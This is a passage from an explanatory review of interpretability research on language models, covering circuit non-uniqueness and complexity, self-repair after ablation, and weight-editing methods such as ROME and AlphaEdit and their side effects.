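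A test that finds no specialisation is convincing only if it can detect specialisation that exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and give a memorised answer. In six models where ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the same test detected the difference.

The two papers, which share an author, agree that researchers shouldn't treat the output of a single search as *the* circuit. They disagree about what differences between circuits imply. Chen and colleagues treat circuits with different connections and equal accuracy as different mechanisms, but the copying experiments show that this inference can fail. It may still hold for the name task, because copying is one of the simplest things a language model does and the penalty on overlap produced name circuits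 that differed much more than the copying circuits did. Someone would have to test whether the two name circuits process information in the same way, for example by exchanging activations between them.

### Counting the explanations in a small network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did so in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. On average, they found 535.8 ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations.

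They also worked in the opposite direction and started from two formulas for XOR:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each formula, researchers looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if changing those neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the formula. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total. A strict causal test can therefore support two incompatible accounts of the same network.

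When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models are far larger but also have far more to do, so we can't tell from this experiment which effect is stronger in them. XOR is also unusually easy to satisfy, since a circuit only has to be right in four cases.

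Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. People who want to edit the model have more reason to care, because a second circuit might still produce the behaviour after the first is removed. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since several may be equally small and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation.

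### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Even finding the smallest circuit for a task may be infeasible. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but a network with 30 neurons has about a billion possible subsets of neurons, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a search needs a way to avoid testing them all.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied networks made only of layers of neurons. They proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces such a network's output on one input is NP-complete. This means there is probably no algorithm that always solves the problem quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Such an algorithm would also give a fast method for a large family of famous problems. Nobody has found one, and most computer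 scientists believe none exists.

Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem harder. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also intractable.

These are worst-case results. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think the evidence so far is against it. For circuits that only have to work on one input, researchers could translate the search into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well, even though that problem has the same worst-case limit.

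Some easier questions can be answered quickly. Researchers can check exactly how much redundancy a small group of neurons has, as Shilov and colleagues did with all 64 combinations of six neurons. They can also settle for what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit before the last removal works, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. For a network with 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests.

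Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why it gives useful results on a problem that is intractable in general. But these circuits can include many unnecessary parts, which may differ from run to run. This would fit the copying experiments, in which only 1 to 2 per cent of the connections specific to one condition turned up in all three runs, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of those common to every condition. Makou and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

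## What do the other circuits do when one is removed?

When a researcher ablates a circuit, the drop in performance reflects both what the circuit did and how the rest of the network behaves without it. Later components often make up for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair, so an essential circuit can look unimportant.

### Measuring an interaction

The interaction of two parts A and B is

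interaction = (loss without both) − (loss without A) − (loss without B)

where "loss" means lost performance. Suppose removing A costs a model 5 percentage points of accuracy, removing B also costs 5, and removing both costs 80. The interaction is 80 − 5 − 5 = 70. Each part looks nearly irrelevant when tested alone, but the model needs at least one of them.

If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. The interaction can also be negative, for example when A and B are links in the same chain. If removing either one lowers the score by 60 points and removing both also lowers it by 60, the interaction is −60, because the first removal has already broken the chain. *Accordion* (2026) reports a real case in a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three layers separately raised the model's prediction error by amounts that sum to 24.65, but removing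 all three at once raised it by only 8.07. In four of eight such comparisons, the sum of the single effects was at least three times the joint effect. In the other four, the two figures were within 5 per cent of each other.

The size of an interaction also depends on how we measure performance. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, and components A and B each add 2 logits to that lead. Removing one component reduces the lead to 1, so the model is still right, but removing both reduces it to −1, so the model is wrong. The interaction is zero in logits but 100 points in accuracy, even though neither component compensates for the other's removal.

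This complicates a result in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), which tested ten transformers trained to sort. Removing single components from a chosen group lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8. Part of that gap is expected because several small losses add up. In one transformer, though, the single removals slightly improved accuracy on average, yet removing the group cut it from 73 per cent to zero. Adding up the individual effects can't explain that drop, but a threshold of the kind just described might.

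### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case of self-repair in a language model was the name circuit in GPT-2 small, where backup name movers took over when the three regular ones were removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three regular name movers reduced the right name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

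To find out whether larger models do the same, researchers needed to know how much damage to expect from ablating a component. Apart from a final scaling step, the logits are a sum of what every component adds to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate each component's "direct effect" on a token's logit without removing anything. Ablating the component should do at least that much damage, because ablation also disturbs the other components that use its output.

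McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating a layer usually changed the output less than the layer's direct effect would suggest. They studied Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, lowered it less.

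For ablations in the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation. Almost all of the response there came from the MLP blocks, so the name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads, describes only part of the compensation.

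McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested only factual recall. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many late heads across several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the logit was higher than before the ablation. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain these results.

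### How the loss is made up

One mechanism is copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", early components of GPT-2 small predict "love", because the word has already appeared. A later head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that copy suppression accounts for about 77 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

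The head, one of the two negative name movers in the name circuit, lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers predict "Mary". When a researcher ablates the name movers, it has less to suppress, so the logit partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads work differently, since they do little to suppress "Mary" in the intact model.

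Neurons can have the same effect as copy suppression. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt.

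The third mechanism involves no component's response. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that grows with the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor *S′* is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified:

change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × old logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

If the old logit is 10, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than a third of the lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they advise treating the figure as rough.

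Later estimates of normalisation's share of the repair are lower. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated ten of the heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 and changes in other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 (14 per cent) for normalisation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put normalisation's share at no more than 4.5 per cent in four newer models. However, they reversed a signal instead of deleting it, and a reversal need not shrink the residual stream.

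### Standing opposition in newer models

Copy suppression is already active before any ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that the same is true of self-repair in general. They had models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families judge statements true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers then weakened those neurons' signal in steps. The signal's strength, *λ*, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when each neuron's value is midway between its values for the two statements, and −1 when those values are swapped.

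If a later component were a dormant backup that switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough and then rise. Instead, the contributions roughly followed straight lines:

contribution = *own* + *γλ*

For example, a component with *own* = 0.5 and *γ* = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 at *λ* = 0 and 2.5 at *λ* = −1. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of *λ* predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range.

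However, a straight line doesn't rule out dormant backups. If *own* is 2 and *γ* is −2, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 at *λ* = 0. The contribution must also start below zero to show that repair releases an existing opposition. It did in the example Ahmad and colleagues feature from each model, but they describe other components as inert at the start. They also selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

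Opposition between layers seems to be common in untouched models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equal in size, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. In the OLMo 7B model, the pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent.

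### Self-repair and model size

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. In each, they ablated enough retrieval heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct effect. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead ended slightly higher than before. The 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. The smaller model normally had 1.1 logits of copy suppression that could weaken, compared with 0.2 in the larger one.

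In a second experiment, they removed about 0.8 logits and froze the components that would otherwise have responded. These are the results for the smallest model, one in the middle and the largest:

| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and copy suppression frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
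| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The large models still have protective responses, since freezing them makes the damage worse. But the other heads' contributions restore little in total. Some heads may help while others do harm, so that the changes largely cancel out. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this.

The trend may not hold for other tasks. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit in factual recall, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored about a third in the name task. Still, the result matters to anyone who knowingly damages a model, such as by rounding its weights to save memory. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, 55 per cent of the lost direct effect reached the output in the smallest model and 91 per cent in the largest.

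### Self-repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method used for GPT-2 that switches off random activations so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues report copy suppression in models trained without it. Dropout may still encourage backups, but self-repair doesn't require it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be why GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the correction between neighbouring layers.

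Nobody ablates a model in normal use, so it is harder to explain why training would produce backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is untested.

A simpler explanation is that repair is a side effect of something that is useful even when the model is intact. Copy suppression lowers the model's loss by correcting overconfident copying. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. They think suppression develops to correct this overshoot. The overshoot and suppression broadly grew together during training, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it.

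Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader version, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error remaining in the stream's current estimate of the answer. If one head fails to supply the name, a later head can correct the remaining error. In support of this, they found that backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, and also in the name task when given the input that the regular name movers receive. Evidence against the hypothesis is that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have backups, and that the S-inhibition heads are part of a sequence of steps that later layers couldn't easily repeat.

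Self-repair could also be an artefact of giving a network activations it would never normally produce. This probably explains some of it, including part of the effect of normalisation, but two controls suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed GPT-2 small about as much as removing the name movers, and the 16 closest matches did not trigger the backup heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Again, the compensation depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the disturbance.

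### Parallel and competing mechanisms

Makou and colleagues distinguish compensation after an ablation from several valid circuits existing side by side in an untouched model. Circuits that run in parallel aren't necessarily substitutes for each other. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. Suppose that removing either pathway lowered accuracy by 80 points and removing both lowered it by 90. The interaction would be −70, whereas backups produce a positive one. Removing each pathway separately would show that both matter, but adding the two effects would give an impossible loss of 160 points.

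Other mechanisms compete to determine the model's output. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues gave models a false statement, then repeated it without the last word, as in "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". One mechanism copies "Google" from the prompt and another recalls "Apple". Ablating the copying mechanism could make the model answer "Apple" even if recall was no stronger than before. A researcher who scored only the final answer might conclude that the ablation had improved the model's memory.

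Competition also makes it hard to assign a component to one side. Ortu and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small help the true answer mainly by lowering the logit of the false word in the prompt. The most important of these heads were the two negative name movers, which work against the right answer in the name task. Ablating them would therefore tend to make the model more accurate on the name task and less accurate when the prompt contains a falsehood.

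### How the choice of ablation changes the answer

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, mean ablation with its average, and resample ablation with its value on another input. Rushing and Nanda compared the three on a late head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream on 91 per cent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive.

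Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows another reason for such differences. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 3, so setting the activation to 3 removes the signal (*λ* = 0). Setting it to zero gives *λ* = −3, which sends the opposite signal at three times its normal strength. If the average over the whole dataset is also 3, mean ablation removes the signal completely for this pair.

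For another pair, the activations might be 4 and 3.8. The midpoint is then 3.9, and a change of only 0.1 moves *λ* by 1. Mean ablation gives *λ* = −9 and zero ablation gives −39. The same procedure can therefore remove the signal from one pair but reverse and greatly amplify it in another. With resample ablation, the value depends on which other input the researcher draws. Two studies of the same neuron can report different amounts of self-repair because they changed its activation by different amounts.

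Replacing a component's output with its average can also preserve information that the ablation was meant to remove. Every sentence in the name task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would preserve that repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over their three-name sentences, where no name repeats. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or using path patching. These precautions make an ablation less disruptive, but they don't reveal a backup that has no effect until another component is removed.

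### Too many combinations to test

To find such backups, a researcher has to remove several parts at once. A network with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing every pair is feasible, but no one could test all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

Testing parts in pairs can also miss interactions. Suppose any one of three parts can do a job alone. Removing one or two of them doesn't reduce performance, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but removing all three reduces it by 80 points. The three-way interaction is the drop from removing all three, minus the single drops and the pair interactions, which here leaves the full 80 points. The name circuit has three name movers and eight backups, so pair tests could miss interactions among as many as eleven heads.

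Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They ablate each remaining component twice, once with the known set in place and once without it, and rank the components by how much their effect grows when the set is missing. For the name circuit, this takes two runs for each of 141 heads, plus two reference runs. The growth combines all the interactions between a head and the known set, so nobody has to measure them one by one.

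A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also proved that such methods cannot find some backups, because a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, slope and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing.

In all eight other models tested, which came from six architecture families, adding the heads the method selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding the same number of random heads. But the method finds backups only for the set of components that the researcher removes first. If the known circuit leaves out a component, that component's backups can stay hidden, and the backups may have backups of their own.

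## Why does editing one behaviour change others?

Model editing means changing chosen weights to alter one fact or behaviour while keeping the rest. An edit affects every input that uses the changed weights, and some of these wider effects are desirable. If an editor updates a model to say that a footballer has changed clubs, the model should also answer reworded questions correctly and give the correct league for his new club. It shouldn't start giving the wrong name for his mother. Both the wanted and unwanted changes come from shared parts of the network, so an editor can't simply aim to change as few other answers as possible.

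### A rank-one edit

Much of the work on editing facts builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which was introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, *W*, as a memory. The first half of the block computes the neurons' activations, and this list of numbers is the key, *k*, which is unrelated to the keys in attention heads. The matrix turns the key into a value, *Wk*, which the block adds to the residual stream. When the model reads "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark and the value carries information about it, including that it is in Seattle.

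To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the name "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, and average the activations to get the key *k*\*.
2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's usual output. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. Change *W* so that it returns *v*\* for *k*\*.

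In the simplest version of step 3, all keys have length 1 and the new matrix is

*W′* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*k*\*ᵀ

The part in brackets is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the matrix returns now. For any other key *k*, the new matrix gives

*W′k* = *Wk* + (*k*\* · *k*)(*v*\* − *Wk*\*)

The factor *k*\* · *k* is the cosine similarity of the two keys. A key at right angles to *k*\* keeps its old value, while a key with a cosine of 0.3 receives 30 per cent of the change. Since keys are lists of neuron activations, the cosine depends on which neurons both subjects activate. The edit moves the value of any key with a positive cosine from "Seattle" towards "Paris", and the value of any key with a negative cosine the opposite way, so another Seattle landmark is likely to drift towards Paris rather than towards a random city.

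ROME's full formula also takes account of which keys the model normally uses. From a sample of Wikipedia text, Meng and colleagues estimate a matrix *C* that records how strongly keys vary in each direction. Another key's share of the change is then

share = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

This correction minimises the total squared disturbance to the sampled keys. It gives less weight to overlap in directions that many keys use, so keys that are rare in the sample can receive more of the change. For example, suppose keys have two dimensions, their average squared size is nine times larger along the first than along the second, and *k*\* is (0.3, 0.95). The keys (1, 0) and (−0.82, 0.57) both have a cosine of 0.3 with *k*\*, so without the correction each would receive 30 per cent of the change. With it, the first receives 4 per cent and the second 56 per cent. A test that covers only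 common subjects could therefore miss much of the damage.

In Meng and colleagues' tests, single ROME edits had little effect on answers about similar subjects. They gave GPT-2 XL false facts, then tested it on similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. The unedited model rated the right answer as more likely than the edit's new one 78.1 per cent of the time. This fell to 75.4 per cent after a ROME edit and 40.4 per cent after ordinary training of one layer on the new fact. When they edited the model with the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, two rival methods also made it describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, but ROME didn't.

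### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations at one place and measured how far the answer recovered. Averaged over many facts, restoring MLP blocks in the middle layers at the last token of the subject helped most, and edits worked best there too. This seemed to confirm that researchers should find where a fact is stored before editing it, and then edit it there.

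In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect.

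The 94.7 per cent figure needs some care because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second model. They also tried editing problems that resembled tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

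Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored at the edited layer, and the old association may still be in the weights. They conclude that tracing where a model carries a fact is a different problem from finding where an edit can best change its output. They tested only short English statements in two models that are small by current standards.

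### Facts that should follow and facts that should stay

ROME's key depends on the subject rather than the question, so the edited matrix returns *v*\* whenever the model processes "Space Needle", whether the question is about its city, height or architect. The new value must therefore encode both the changed location and everything else the block contributed about the landmark. Tests on neighbouring subjects can't show whether it does.

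Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test set that covers other facts about the same subject, as well as facts that follow from the edit. They call the changes that an edit implies its ripple effects. Their example gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Example | What should happen |
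|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas's siblings | Now include Prince |
| Composition through the new object | Professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Nicholas's |
| Composition through another subject | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Now include Nicholas |
| Alias | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Nicholas |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling | Stays true |
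| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions whose supporting facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, average accuracy for ROME and two other weight-editing methods was only 38 to 66 per cent, depending on the model. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. But for ROME on GPT-2 XL, average accuracy was 26.5 per cent on logical generalisation, which tests facts that should change with the edit, and 37.6 per cent on relation specificity, which tests facts that should stay the same. In this model, ROME therefore failed to update many related facts and changed most of the tested facts that it should have preserved.

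The rank-one formula suggests why the two failures occur together. Other facts about Prince use the edited key, so the full change can affect them. A question that starts from Nicholas uses a different key and may receive almost none of the change, even though its answer follows logically from the edit. Meng and colleagues had noted that their edits work in one direction, so linking a landmark and its city in both directions takes two edits. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince, so the model has to identify him first. If it does so after the edited layer, the edit comes too early to affect the answer.

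Leftover copies of the old fact account for a minority of the failures. In samples of 200 failures from each of three ROME-edited models, the model still gave the old answer in 20.5 to 27 per cent of cases. The rest were wrong or irrelevant answers, or non-answers such as "unknown". ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation in GPT-J was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen facts but 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts.

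Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" and left the weights unchanged. On average, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by more than 10 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The model can apparently reason more reliably from a fact in its prompt than from one written into a single layer. But the change lasts only while the fact stays in the prompt.

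*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted spread mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which matches the role of the cosine in the rank-one formula. The model learns these similarities in training, and they need not match the logical connections between facts. An edit can spread to the facts it logically affects, and only those, if the model's similarities match those connections.

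### Damage from many edits

Small side effects add up over many edits. Suppose an unrelated key has a cosine of 0.02 with every edited key, and the edits are all the same size but in unrelated directions. Each edit changes that key's value by 2 per cent as much as editing the key directly would. After 2,000 edits, the total change is typically √2000 × 0.02, or about 89 per cent of a direct edit.

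Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, measured the damage from 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3 8B. After editing with ROME, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for only 64.4 per cent of the edited facts, so later edits had apparently undone many earlier ones. On neighbouring subjects, it gave the right answer the higher probability 49.4 per cent of the time, down from 89.5 per cent before editing and close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers, did only slightly better, at 65.7 and 51.6 per cent. GPT-J, however, retained 98.6 per cent of MEMIT's edits, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

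AlphaEdit tries to prevent this by allowing edits only in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looks for their null space, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. It then projects each update onto that space, which removes everything else from the update. If Δ is the update, *P* the projection and *K*₀ the matrix of existing keys, the condition is

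Δ*PK*₀ = 0

so (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀, and every existing key returns its old value.

For example, suppose keys have three dimensions and all the existing ones have a third coordinate of zero. The new key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). An unprojected edit would give the existing key (1, 0, 0) 60 per cent of the change. After projection, the edit responds only to the third coordinate, so (1, 0, 0) receives none of the change, but the new key can still receive all of it because its third coordinate is 0.8.

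This becomes difficult when the new key has only a small third coordinate, as in (0.995, 0, 0.1). To produce the full change from a coordinate of 0.1, the edit must respond to it ten times as strongly as it would to a coordinate of 1. A key outside the sample that points along the third dimension would then receive ten times the intended change. AlphaEdit penalises large updates, so it would probably make a weaker edit instead. A subject whose key closely resembles existing keys is therefore hard to edit without disturbing them.

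Real keys also leave no perfectly empty directions. In LLaMA3 8B, a key has 14,336 dimensions, and 100,000 keys are more than enough to fill them all. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as empty if the existing keys use it very little. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit retained 98.9 per cent of the new facts in LLaMA3. Its score on neighbouring subjects was 67.9 per cent, far better than ROME's but still more than 20 points below the unedited model's.

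Later work confirms that the protection is incomplete. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a null space estimated from a limited sample is only approximate, and cites a study that measured how the resulting leaks build up over successive edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment that used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 edits to LLaMA3, in 100 rounds of 100. The directions in which the edited weight matrix acts most strongly hardly moved at first, but by the end they had rotated far, and the model's scores on a general test of language understanding had collapsed. AlphaEdit postpones the damage, but anyone making thousands of edits still has to check abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

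### Circuit distance and the spread of edits

It is harder to predict where an edit will spread when it changes a way of reasoning than when it changes a fact, because a way of reasoning has no subject to serve as a natural key. *Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the distance between two circuits predicts whether an edit to one will spread to the other.

Lei and colleagues used logic puzzles built from 256 templates and treated each template as one reasoning pattern. In one pattern, A or B implies C, and C is false, so B must be false. A puzzle may state this in meaningless letters or in a story about mountains and erosion. The model answers true, false or undetermined. An editor who corrects the model's answer to one puzzle wants the correction to carry over to other puzzles with the same pattern, which the researchers call generality. The editor also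 wants the model to keep its right answers on other patterns, which they call locality. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on one puzzle at a time, larger training steps improved generality but worsened locality.

To find each pattern's circuit, they estimated the effect of every connection by attribution, averaged over ten puzzles, and kept the top 5 per cent. The corrupted version of each puzzle asked about a variable in the premises instead of the conclusion, to separate reasoning from recall. They then compared circuits with three distances. The first is a weighted version of the Jaccard index:

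distance = 1 − (sum of the smaller weights) / (sum of the larger weights)

Suppose three connections have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 in one circuit and 0.3, 0 and 0.4 in the other. The smaller weights for each connection add up to 0.3 and the larger ones to 1.1, so the first measure gives a distance of 1 − 0.3/1.1, or 0.73. The second measure, edit distance, adds up the differences between the weights and divides by the same 1.1, giving 0.8/1.1, which is also 0.73. The two always agree, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The third measure, optimal transport, calculates the least movement of weight needed to turn one circuit into the other, so two circuits can be close if they use similar connections without sharing any. Lei and colleagues therefore have two independent measures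 rather than three.

Next, they fine-tuned the model on puzzles from one pattern and recorded how much its accuracy changed on another. The effects of edits spread more between closer circuits on every measure, and the trend held across different amounts of editing, random seeds and subsets of the data. They call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe the spread as proportional to circuit overlap.

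They found a correlation, which is weaker than a law. Closely related logic patterns may have similar wording or answers, which could both bring their circuits closer and make edits spread, without the circuits causing the spread. Their measure of spread also ignores whether accuracy rises or falls. If correcting one pattern raises accuracy on another from 50 to 60 per cent, that counts as much as a fall to 40, so some of the "interference" may be helpful generalisation. Circuit distance is also informative only if different tasks have distinguishable circuits, and Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were hardly distinguishable between tasks.

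### Reshaping circuits before an edit

Changing the distances and then observing the edits would be a better test of cause and effect. Lei and colleagues do something close to this with a method called REdit, which retrains the model before anyone edits it. For each puzzle, it lists how important every connection is. A loss term then rewards similar lists for puzzles with the same pattern and different lists for puzzles with different patterns. With one comparison of each kind, the loss is

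loss = −log[*e*ˢ / (*e*ˢ + *e*ᵈ)]

where *s* is the cosine similarity of two lists from the same pattern and *d* that of two lists from different patterns. If *s* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.5, the loss is 0.64. If training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.37. REdit thus tries to increase sharing where the editor wants an edit to spread and reduce it elsewhere.

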